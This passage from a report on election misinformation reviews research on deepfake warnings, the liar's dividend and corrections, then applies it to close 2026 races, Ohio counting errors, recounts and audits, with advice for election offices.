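The specific warning nearly halved the deepfake's influence, but almost half of the people who read it still relied on the video. Disbelief in the warning may be part of the reason but can't be all of it, because in the first experiment 28 of the 52 warned viewers who agreed that the video was a deepfake still relied on it to judge Carter guilty. A third experiment, about a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat, had similar results.

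The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each. The scenario was also invented, so participants could reasonably have treated the clip as part of a story in which Carter was corrupt. The researchers concede that they can't rule this out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants watched a deepfake video in which a supposed witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific deepfake warning reduced belief in his guilt without eliminating it. Telling viewers that the witness had fraud convictions also reduced it, but the two together removed only about half of the video's effect.

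One explanation is that people build a mental account of an event and dislike gaps in it. If a warning discredits the witness but nobody names another driver, the politician is still the only suspect. This suggests that an election office should say more than "The video is fake," which doesn't tell voters where the ballots are. Adding "Our ballots are in the vault, and the log shows that nobody opened it on Tuesday" gives them a true account to replace the false one. Neither team tested such a replacement, so this advice is based on theory.

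Fakes can also damage a person's reputation even when most viewers doubt them. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The Americans saw a fake video in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters. Most found it hard to believe, yet they thought less of her afterwards, especially if they had liked her before. A fact-check shown right after the video further reduced belief in it but did not repair her reputation. Most of the damage faded on its own within the week.

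If a forged confession from a clerk appears two days before certification, some board members may accept that it is fake and still feel uneasy about her vote totals when they have to certify them. A written reconciliation of the number of ballots with the number of voters would give them something to rely on besides their opinion of her.

### Labels and general warnings

Labels on AI-generated content work a little like these warnings but are weaker. In the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while labels on social media are often small and easy to miss. Many labels also indicate only that AI made the item, not whether its claim is false. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which such labels reduced belief in online content but barely changed people's stated willingness to engage with it.

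Labels can also change how people judge other content. Some studies have found that when a platform labels only some of its misleading content, users assume the rest is true. Others have found that warnings about AI make people distrust both true and false content. Spearing and colleagues saw a hint of this broader distrust, as warned participants also had less trust in the video's introductory voiceover.

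General warnings perform worst on this count. In the bribery experiment, telling people that deepfakes exist made them no more likely to identify the fake but less willing to believe the genuine recording. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. People also seem unable to apply them. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that 21.6 percent of participants in a British experiment correctly picked the one deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

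There is little evidence that advice on spotting fakes, like the tip in New Mexico to listen for extra background noise, protects voters. An election office would do better to use that space for its polling hours and a phone number.

### Calling a genuine recording a fake

The bribery results are a warning to officials that a false denial can work. When the researchers told people that a genuine recording was a deepfake, the share who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from about 90 to 66 percent.

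The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched real offensive remarks by a former politician. Some then read an invented statement in which he dismissed the story as misinformation, either by saying that nobody can know what is true anymore or by blaming his opponents.

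When the story was written, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Against video, denials did not work in three of four tests. They worked modestly in the other, when he blamed his opponents just after the 2022 elections.

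Newer evidence is less reassuring about video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of American state legislators slurring their speech (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants rated the legislators' leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 when the legislators blamed a deepfake and 3.0 when they apologized for being drunk. Because an apology confirms the accusation, the experiment can't show that lying works better than saying nothing. The participants also knew little about the politicians and had no other evidence.

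Audio recordings, such as one of a deputy clerk telling a colleague to leave a tray of ballots until Thursday, may be the hardest cases for election offices. Schiff and colleagues leave the effect of denying audio as an open question. They also point out that a person who honestly denies a convincing video may gain as little as a liar does. In one of their experiments, a fact-check that rejected a politician's false claim erased the small gain he had made from it.

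### Whether corrections backfire

For years, many writers on misinformation feared that correcting a false belief would strengthen it. The idea owes much to a 2010 study by Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which reading a correction made some conservatives more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Larger experiments since then have rarely found the effect. Nyhan and Reifler also coauthored the 2025 experiments in the United States and Brazil, in which corrections often helped the most misinformed people the most.

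Linegar and colleagues found no backlash among Republicans, who had believed the rumors most strongly at the start. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation What Works* (2024) reviews tests of nine ways to counter election misinformation and concludes that corrections generally work and don't make people distrust accurate information. Election offices therefore have little reason to stay silent for fear of hardening opinions.

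CISA's guide gives a different reason for silence: a denial may introduce the rumor to people who had not heard it. The experiments test this only indirectly. Participants who read CISA's rumors together with the facts ended up believing less in fraud than people who had read neither, so a good explanation did not spread the belief on average. But most Americans already knew the general accusation. A story about one unlocked drop box would be new to nearly everyone who read the county's denial, and none of these studies tested a rumor like that. Weighing how far a rumor has spread before responding is still reasonable for small local stories, but an office has less reason to do so for familiar claims about drop boxes or voting machines.

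The evidence for opening an entry with the fact is similarly limited. Carey and colleagues used CISA's format, which puts the reality above the rumor, and it worked. They did not compare it with the opposite order, so the explanation may have mattered more than the order.

### From a survey to an election

Participants in these experiments had to read the corrections. Carey and colleagues kept each article on the screen for at least ten seconds and then asked a question about it. Anyone who answered wrongly had to read it again, up to two more times. But voters can ignore a county's website. If one in 20 of a county's 40,000 voters reads a correction and it persuades 4 percent of them, it changes 80 minds. An office might gain more by getting the same text onto local television than by improving the wording.

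Effects also fade, though at different rates. The table covers the experiments that returned to the same people later.

| Correction | Last clear result | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunking from CISA's text (Carey and colleagues) | One to two months | Less belief in fraud in 2020 |
| Statements by Republicans (Carey and colleagues) | Same day | One isolated gain in confidence about three months later |
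| AI-written prebunks (Linegar and colleagues) | About a week | Less belief in the rumor, but no gain in confidence |
| 24 lessons (Stagnaro and colleagues) | Two weeks | More confidence in elections |

Some of the apparent fading may reflect smaller samples, since only 54 percent of the American panel was still answering after three months. The later estimates were not measurably different from the first ones. The two-week result for the lessons also came after Trump had won, when many Republicans had less reason to suspect fraud. The comparison is fair because the control group also experienced his win, but it doesn't show whether the lessons' effect would have lasted if he had lost.

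Losing an election strongly affects voters' confidence in the count. Carey and colleagues cite surveys from 2020 in which confidence in the national vote count fell from 56 to 28 percent among Trump's supporters after the election and rose from 61 to 88 percent among his opponents. The best correction in their American experiment moved Republicans by 11 points under ideal conditions. An office that explains its canvass in October shouldn't expect this to satisfy the losing side in November, but it can reasonably hope that fewer people will believe a particular false story about the count. It should repeat the explanation after the polls close because the effect of the first one may have worn off.

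Changing what people believe also doesn't necessarily get them to vote. In a large California field experiment described by Stagnaro and colleagues, researchers mailed voters information about ballot tracking and the safeguards on voting by mail, but turnout did not measurably increase. Doubts about fraud may not have kept those people from voting, or a letter may have been too weak to remove those doubts. Either way, a clerk can't use a survey result on confidence to predict how many votes her correction will save.

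### The phone call nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested corrections of a voice clone that gave false voting instructions, the kind of fake that an election office most needs to answer quickly. No one measured the effect of the denial in New Hampshire either.

A correction may well work better here than it did against the bribery video, because it can replace the false date with the true one and so doesn't leave voters without an answer. Polling hours are also not part of anyone's political identity, and even people who distrust the clerk have little reason to think she would lie about them.

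A voter may not trust a correction that arrives the same way as the fake. If a clerk answers a fake Sunday call with a real one in her own voice on Monday, a sensible listener could conclude that the second call was the fake. The office should therefore ask people to look up their polling place on the state's website or phone the number printed on their sample ballot. A voter who half remembers both messages may also remember only vaguely that something changed, which might be enough to keep a busy person from going to the polls.

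Researchers could test much of this safely by playing volunteers a call in which an official's cloned voice gives the wrong day for an invented town's election. Some volunteers would then hear nothing more, some would hear that the call was fake, and some would hear only the correct day and hours. A few days later, the researchers would ask them when the town votes. Their answers would matter more than whether they recognized the clone, because a voter who believes the call was genuine but knows that the polls open on Tuesday can still vote.

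An election office can't withhold the correct date from voters for an experiment, but after a real attack it could send everyone the date and randomly vary the rest of the message. Along with the date, half would read that the earlier call was a fake and half would read only the voting hours. The public record of who voted would later show whether one version brought more people to the polls.

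## What a margin of a few hundred votes changes

If a correction reaches half of the people who heard a lie about voting and persuades most of those it reaches, an election office could be pleased, but some of the damage would remain. In most races that wouldn't matter, because the winner leads by thousands of votes. But in November 2026, a few candidates won by a few hundred votes, and some won by one vote.

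### The closest races of 2026

In Minnesota's 1st congressional district, Democrat Jake Johnson led the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, by 322 votes when the state certified the first count, according to CBS News' *Rep. Brad Finstad requests hand recount in Minnesota's 1st District* (2026). At Finstad's request, officials in 21 counties recounted more than 325,000 ballots by hand. When they finished on 3 December, Johnson led by 317 votes, according to MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026).

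Republican Representative Virginia Foxx trailed Chuck Hubbard by just over 300 votes in North Carolina's 5th district when she asked for a recount (Greene 2026, *How Do Election Recounts Work*). The recount confirmed a 330-vote lead for Hubbard, and Foxx conceded (McMorris 2026, *Virginia Foxx Concedes to Chuck Hubbard After Recount*).

Pennsylvania's 41st state House district was closer still. Walker (2026) reports in *Razor-close Pennsylvania state House election may be heading to a recount* that Republican Brett Miller led on election day, but provisional, military and overseas ballots put Democrat Brad Chambers ahead by 28 votes that Friday. After the recount, Chambers led by 30 votes, 14,295 to 14,265, according to WHP 580's *Chambers Wins State House Race After Recount* (2026).

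Four candidates for the New Hampshire House won by a single vote, according to a Boston Globe report quoted in Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). One of them, Vivian Marie Hall of Franklin, had been three votes short on election day (Wisniewski, *After a recount, NH House seat decided by a single vote*, 2026).

These leads differ in size, but each is about 0.1 percent of the ballots cast in its race. Johnson's is 317 votes, Hubbard's is 330 out of 287,000, and Chambers's is 30 out of about 28,600.

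News coverage of these recounts mentions no AI-generated content aimed at the voters or the count. This is only weak evidence that none existed, because reporters were covering vote totals and could easily have missed a voice message that reached a few thousand phones. The campaigns may also have run AI-generated ads, as campaigns elsewhere did. Neither the Minnesota seat nor the Pennsylvania one affected which party controlled the chamber, so the incentive to interfere was probably weaker than in a 30-vote race that decided control of a legislature.

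### How many votes a fake could cost

Nobody has measured how many votes a false message about voting costs. A rough formula at least shows which quantities matter:

Votes lost = people reached × share who believe the message × share of believers who then stay home × (1 − share the correction reaches × share it persuades)

Suppose 10 percent of the people reached believe the message and 5 percent of those would stay home because of it. The office's correction reaches half of them and persuades 60 percent of that half, so it recovers 30 percent of the votes that would have been lost. The net loss is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 10,000 = 35 votes per 10,000 people reached. If the message went only to one candidate's supporters, it would erase a 28-vote lead after reaching 8,000 people and a 322-vote lead after reaching 92,000.

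An attacker could easily reach 8,000 people. Steve Kramer's contractor placed 9,581 calls in New Hampshire in about an hour. But 8,000 people would be more than half of Chambers's voters, and 92,000 would be more than half of either candidate's voters in Minnesota. The two attacks are about equally hard relative to the size of the electorate, but the small race is much cheaper to attack and fewer reporters are watching it.

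The attacker also has to know who supports whom. If 60 percent of the people reached back one candidate and 40 percent back the other, most of the losses cancel out, and the net loss falls from 35 votes per 10,000 people to 7. The attacker would then have to reach 40,000 people to erase a 28-vote lead, more than voted in the Pennsylvania race. Pennsylvania's voter rolls show party registration, so a caller there could choose targets fairly well. Minnesota voters don't register by party, so a caller there would have to guess.

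The table changes the other inputs while assuming perfect targeting.

| Scenario | Believe | Stay home | Correction reaches / persuades | Votes lost per 10,000 reached | People needed to erase 28 votes | People needed to erase 322 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 5% | 50% / 60% | 35 | 8,000 | 92,000 |
| No correction | 10% | 5% | none | 50 | 5,600 | 64,400 |
| Excellent correction | 10% | 5% | 90% / 80% | 14 | 20,000 | 230,000 |
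| Skeptical voters | 2% | 2% | 50% / 60% | 3 | 100,000 | 1,150,000 |
| False voting day | 10% | 50% | 50% / 60% | 350 | 800 | 9,200 |
| False voting day, excellent correction | 10% | 50% | 90% / 80% | 140 | 2,000 | 23,000 |

The excellent correction works on 72 percent of the people who believed the lie, more than most offices could hope for. It still leaves 14 lost votes for every 10,000 people reached, far more than the margin in any of the four New Hampshire seats. A correction can remove the effect completely only if it reaches and persuades everyone who believed the lie.

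A false election date does much more harm than a discouraging story because people who believe it don't have to decide to give up voting. Someone who thinks the election is on Wednesday will stay home on Tuesday while still intending to vote. The 50 percent share is a guess and may be low.

The guesses about voters affect the loss more than anything the office does afterward, though the correction is the part the office controls. Going from skeptical voters to a false voting day multiplies the loss by 125, while going from no correction to an excellent one divides it by less than four.

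The formula probably understates the loss. It assumes that people who believe the rumor are as likely as anyone else to see the correction, but people who don't follow local news may be both more likely to believe it and less likely to see the correction. A correction also helps only if it arrives while the voter can still get to the polls.

### An effect too small to measure

After a close race, the losing campaign may want to know whether a fake made the difference, but a survey can't answer this. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a loss of 35 votes per 10,000 people is about a third of one point. To detect a drop in turnout that small reliably, researchers would need to compare about 300,000 people who got the message with 300,000 similar people who did not. That is nearly twice as many people as voted in Minnesota's 1st district.

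Official records of who voted are better than a survey, because people misremember or lie about whether they voted. But even these records can't reliably reveal an effect of a few dozen votes. Suppose an attacker called 8,000 people and investigators compared their turnout with that of 8,000 similar people nobody called. If about 60 percent of each group normally votes, chance alone could move the difference by about 120 votes in either direction. A true loss of 28 votes could therefore show up as anything from a loss of nearly 150 to a gain of about 90. Knowing how often each person had voted before would narrow that range, but not nearly enough to detect a loss that small. For the same reason, any study of the people on Kramer's call list could find an effect of several hundred votes but not one of 30.

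In a race with a 30-vote margin, an election office shouldn't try to reassure people by announcing that a fake "had no effect on the result", because nobody can know this. The office can say how many people reported the message, when it issued the correct information, and that the count of the ballots it received is accurate. The losing side can't show that the fake changed the result either, but it can keep making the claim without proof.

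### The fake recording in Slovakia

The best-known claim that a deepfake decided an election comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, someone posted audio in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately called it a fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The recording spread during the two-day campaign silence, which made it harder to answer. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer party, and some commentators abroad suggested that a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

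The result was not close enough to make that likely. Smer got about 23 percent of the vote and Progressive Slovakia about 18 percent, a gap of about 148,000 votes. At 35 lost votes per 10,000 people reached, the recording would have needed an audience of 42 million in a country of fewer than six million. This comparison understates the recording's possible effect a little, because the fake was meant to change votes rather than keep people at home, and each switch between the two parties moves the gap by two votes. Even so, about 74,000 people would have had to switch, roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia.

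Polling error could explain why Progressive Slovakia lost after some late polls had put it level with Smer or ahead, though supporters of the claim can cite those polls as a sign that something changed in the last days. Two exit polls on election day also wrongly put Progressive Slovakia first, even though they questioned people who had already voted, after the recording had spread. Votes changed by the recording can't account for that error, so the earlier polls may have overstated the party's support too.

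Finishing first might not have put Šimečka in power. Fico formed a government because Smer, Hlas and the Slovak National Party together held 79 of the 150 seats, and Hlas could choose its partners.

The recording may well have changed some votes. A few thousand could have shifted without anyone being able to detect it, and that would have been plenty to change the result in a race like Pennsylvania's 41st. But a defeat that follows a fake is not evidence that the fake caused it.

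### When the rumor about the count is true

After the polls close, a false date can make people lose their vote only if they still have a ballot problem to fix. Rumors shift to the count, and some of them are true.

On 23 November 2026, Lucas County, Ohio, which includes Toledo, certified results showing that Republican Edward Schimmel had won the 44th state House district by 40 votes. On 1 December the county's board of elections announced that it had left out 2,567 ballots. With those ballots included, Democrat David Fournier won by 312 votes.

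*Ohio county explains how 2,500 uncounted ballots flipped closely watched state House* (Knutson, 2026) describes how the ballots went uncounted. Two days into early voting, staff noticed a library tax question on the ballots of a precinct outside the library district, and they had to rebuild the election database. They first saved the votes counted so far onto storage devices, but nobody loaded those votes back in once the database was running again. The paper ballots were in secure storage the whole time, according to ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026).

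The 40-vote margin was small enough to require a recount. While preparing for it, staff found thousands more paper ballots than counted votes. Fournier's wife, Sarah, told Tobias (2026), in *Ohio candidate’s wife plays detective to discover uncounted ballots*, that she had found the discrepancy before it became public. According to Mock (2026), in *Recount confirms win for Ohio Democrat who flipped state House seat*, she had compared the state's early-voting data with the county's certified results and reported the mismatch to the board.

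Her report had many features of a typical false rumor. It came from the losing candidate's family, after certification, and implied that the county had failed to count thousands of early votes. An office that judged claims by how they sounded would have dismissed it. An office with a pre-approved statement that "the county has counted every ballot" could have unknowingly published a falsehood on any day between 23 November and 1 December.

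Suppose somebody had posted a cloned voice of the county's elections director that week, "admitting" that thousands of early votes were missing. The claim would have been true even though the recording was fake, so a denial that dealt only with the recording would have misled readers. Before denying a claim about the count, staff need to repeat the check that exposed the error, comparing the number of paper ballots with the number of counted votes.

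The board acknowledged its failure, apologized to voters and both campaigns, and approved an independent review. The apology gave a cause, dates and a number of ballots, which Schimmel's supporters could check. Frank LaRose, the Republican secretary of state, sent a bipartisan team to watch the recount and called for new leadership in the county. Schimmel asked for the county's records and said it would be "premature" to commit to a lawsuit, Mock reports.

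Wyandot County, in rural northwestern Ohio, had a smaller error and answered more quickly. On 8 November an account on X correctly pointed out that the county's results listed 9,855 votes for governor but only 8,739 ballots. When a fact-checker phoned the next day, the county's elections director, Darcy Zimmerman, said that "those numbers do not math" and that her staff were working with the secretary of state's office to find out why. She added that this was the reason the totals were unofficial, according to Lead Stories' *Wyandot County, Ohio, Unofficial Results DO Show More Votes Than Ballots* (2026).

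By 12 November the cause was public. Staff had tested the equipment with a mock election in one precinct and had not deleted its votes before the real voting began. Redpath (2026), the Libertarian candidate for the U.S. Senate, describes in *I Knew Something Was Wrong with Wyandot County, Ohio’s Vote Totals* how he had noticed the problem. A socialist rival had 11.49 percent of the vote in this conservative county but no more than 3.26 percent anywhere else in Ohio. Redpath thought this was a mistake, not fraud. The error did not change who won any race.

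Zimmerman confirmed what was true and said what she did not yet know. But the impossible totals were still on the county's website, apparently with no warning, when the fact-check came out. Her office could have added a line at the top of the document saying that it contained an error under investigation, which would have reached people who never read fact-checks. Officials in Westchester County had also had to explain a real failure before they understood its cause.

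### What recounts and audits can repair

Officials can fix a wrong count if they have the paper ballots. In Minnesota, hand counting barely changed the margin, because both candidates gained a similar number of votes. The two campaigns challenged 152 ballots, which a state board was due to judge on 8 December. Even if the board moved all 152 votes from Johnson to Finstad, Johnson's lead would shrink by 304, and Johnson would still win by 13.

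Recounts seldom change who wins. *Think the Election Was Stolen?* (Griffiths, 2026) describes a study of 7,437 statewide general elections between 2000 and 2025 by FairVote, a group that campaigns for changes to voting systems. Three of the 37 completed recounts reversed the result, all in races where the original lead was below 0.06 percent. In the 2004 Washington governor's race, a 261-vote lead for Republican Dino Rossi became a 129-vote win for Democrat Christine Gregoire. The leads in Minnesota, North Carolina and Pennsylvania in 2026 were all larger than 0.06 percent, and all three held.

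FairVote's figures are less reassuring for small districts, where a few misread ballots make up a larger share of the vote. Hall's seat in Franklin changed hands when the count moved by four votes. NH Election Results, a website of New Hampshire's House Republicans, lists at least six seats where the lead was two or three votes before recounts. In one of them, Cheshire 18, the recount left the winners in place (Saari, 2026, *Cheshire 18 recount confirms Democratic seat winners*).

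Greene found that 26 states and Washington, D.C., automatically recount races decided within a set margin, and that candidates or voters can request a recount in 41 states and D.C. Pennsylvania has no automatic recounts in legislative races, so voters had to file petitions in all 32 precincts of the 41st district to get one.

An audit is a cheaper check in which officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine results. The sample has to grow quickly as the margin shrinks. In one common method, the number of ballots needed to keep the chance of approving a wrong winner to 5 percent or less is roughly 6 divided by the square of the margin. With a 10 percent margin, that is about 600 ballots. With a 0.1 percent margin, it is about six million, far more than were cast in these races, so officials would have to count every ballot by hand. Audits are therefore much more useful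 for answering a rumor that machines flipped a landslide than one about a race that close.

A sample drawn only from batches that officials know they counted can also miss ballots left out of the totals, like those in Lucas County. *Lucas County missed more than 2,500 ballots* (Evans, 2026) reports that the county's audit apparently did not catch the error, while ABC News reports that the audit took place after the discovery. Either way, auditors need a list of every ballot container, and it can't come from the counting software.

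Lucas County's board certified a wrong result, which stood for eight days before the board announced the error. The Associated Press reports in *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results* (2026) that the board voted unanimously to certify the new totals after the recount confirmed Fournier's lead. Ohio's county boards have two members from each major party, so a unanimous vote has the support of both. LaRose then certified the statewide results but warned that checks would continue, and he can still file an amended certification if they lead to more changes.

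None of these checks can recover a vote that nobody cast. If a false message had kept 28 of Chambers's supporters at home, the recount in Lancaster County would have come out the same, because there would have been no ballots from them to count. An office that finds out on election day can still ask a judge to keep the polls open later. After election day, the only remedy is a new election, which is very rare. North Carolina ordered one in 2019 for its 9th congressional district, where Republican Mark Harris had led by 905 votes, because an operative working for his campaign had run an illegal scheme to collect absentee ballots. Investigators in that case had witnesses and ballot records, but a candidate who blamed a cloned voice would have to show how many people it had kept at home, which can't be determined from surveys and voting records.

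### Whether to answer more rumors in a close race

CISA's checklist doesn't consider the margin of a race. An office that wants to answer rumors sooner in close races has a practical problem before election day, because nobody knows which races will be close. Finstad had won by nearly 17 percentage points in 2024, according to ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026), and few people expected his seat to change hands. A ballot with a predictable governor's race may also include a town council race decided by one vote.

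Election officials should answer false voting instructions immediately in every election, even when the polls are lopsided, because a lost vote matters to the person who lost it.

Once the polls have closed and the office knows the margin, it has a stronger case for answering more rumors about the count, because reporters and campaigns are already watching and a denial is less likely to spread the rumor. The most important audience may also be just the members of the board, the trailing candidate and a judge. A rumor that reaches only them won't be visible on social media, but they have to decide within days whether to certify, sue or concede.

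Answering rumors takes staff time, which is scarce during a recount. In Lancaster County, staff had to rescan 39,000 mail ballots for the recount, and the campaigns had to review 167 ballots on which the voter had marked too many choices or too few. People doing that work can't also rebut every post. It would be better to publish one update at the same hour every day, giving the number of ballots counted, the number still to count and the next step. The office could then write separate answers only to claims that name a particular batch, machine or person, which would also keep its website from becoming a list of accusations.

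### The risk of seeming partisan

When everyone knows who is ahead, nearly every correction helps one side. If a clerk explains that a late batch of mail ballots is genuine, she helps whichever candidate gained from it, and if she stays silent, she helps the other. But she can show that she would have said the same thing if the other candidate had gained.

It is best for an office to settle its rule for which rumors to answer before any votes are in. It might decide in September to answer every specific claim about its own ballots within four hours and not to answer opinions about candidates. Both parties' local chairs could then review the rule and raise objections before the count. During the count, the office's written record of its decisions would show whether staff had followed the rule.

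An election office's statements should leave the candidates out. "We counted 1,140 mail ballots today, all of which arrived by the deadline" gives voters the facts, while "claims by the Miller campaign are false" would draw the clerk into the contest. The office should also correct errors in its own numbers as quickly and prominently as it corrects other people's claims, whichever candidate the error favored.

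It helps if both campaigns take part in the checking. In Lancaster County, representatives of both had to agree on any change to the tally from the 167 disputed ballots, so neither could say the other's friends had made the decision. Miller conceded after the recount and congratulated Chambers. In North Carolina, Foxx, who had requested the recount, praised "fair and free elections" in her concession statement (Eastwood, 2026, *Recount Doesn’t Change Order In 5th District Race, Foxx Issues Statement*).

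The mood in 2026 may have made such concessions easier. News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) reports that an Arizona county official told fellow Republicans, the day after their heavy losses, that election denialism had to stop. But a candidate who loses by 30 votes when control of Congress depends on the seat will be under much more pressure to keep fighting, so a clerk can't count on a concession to end the rumors.
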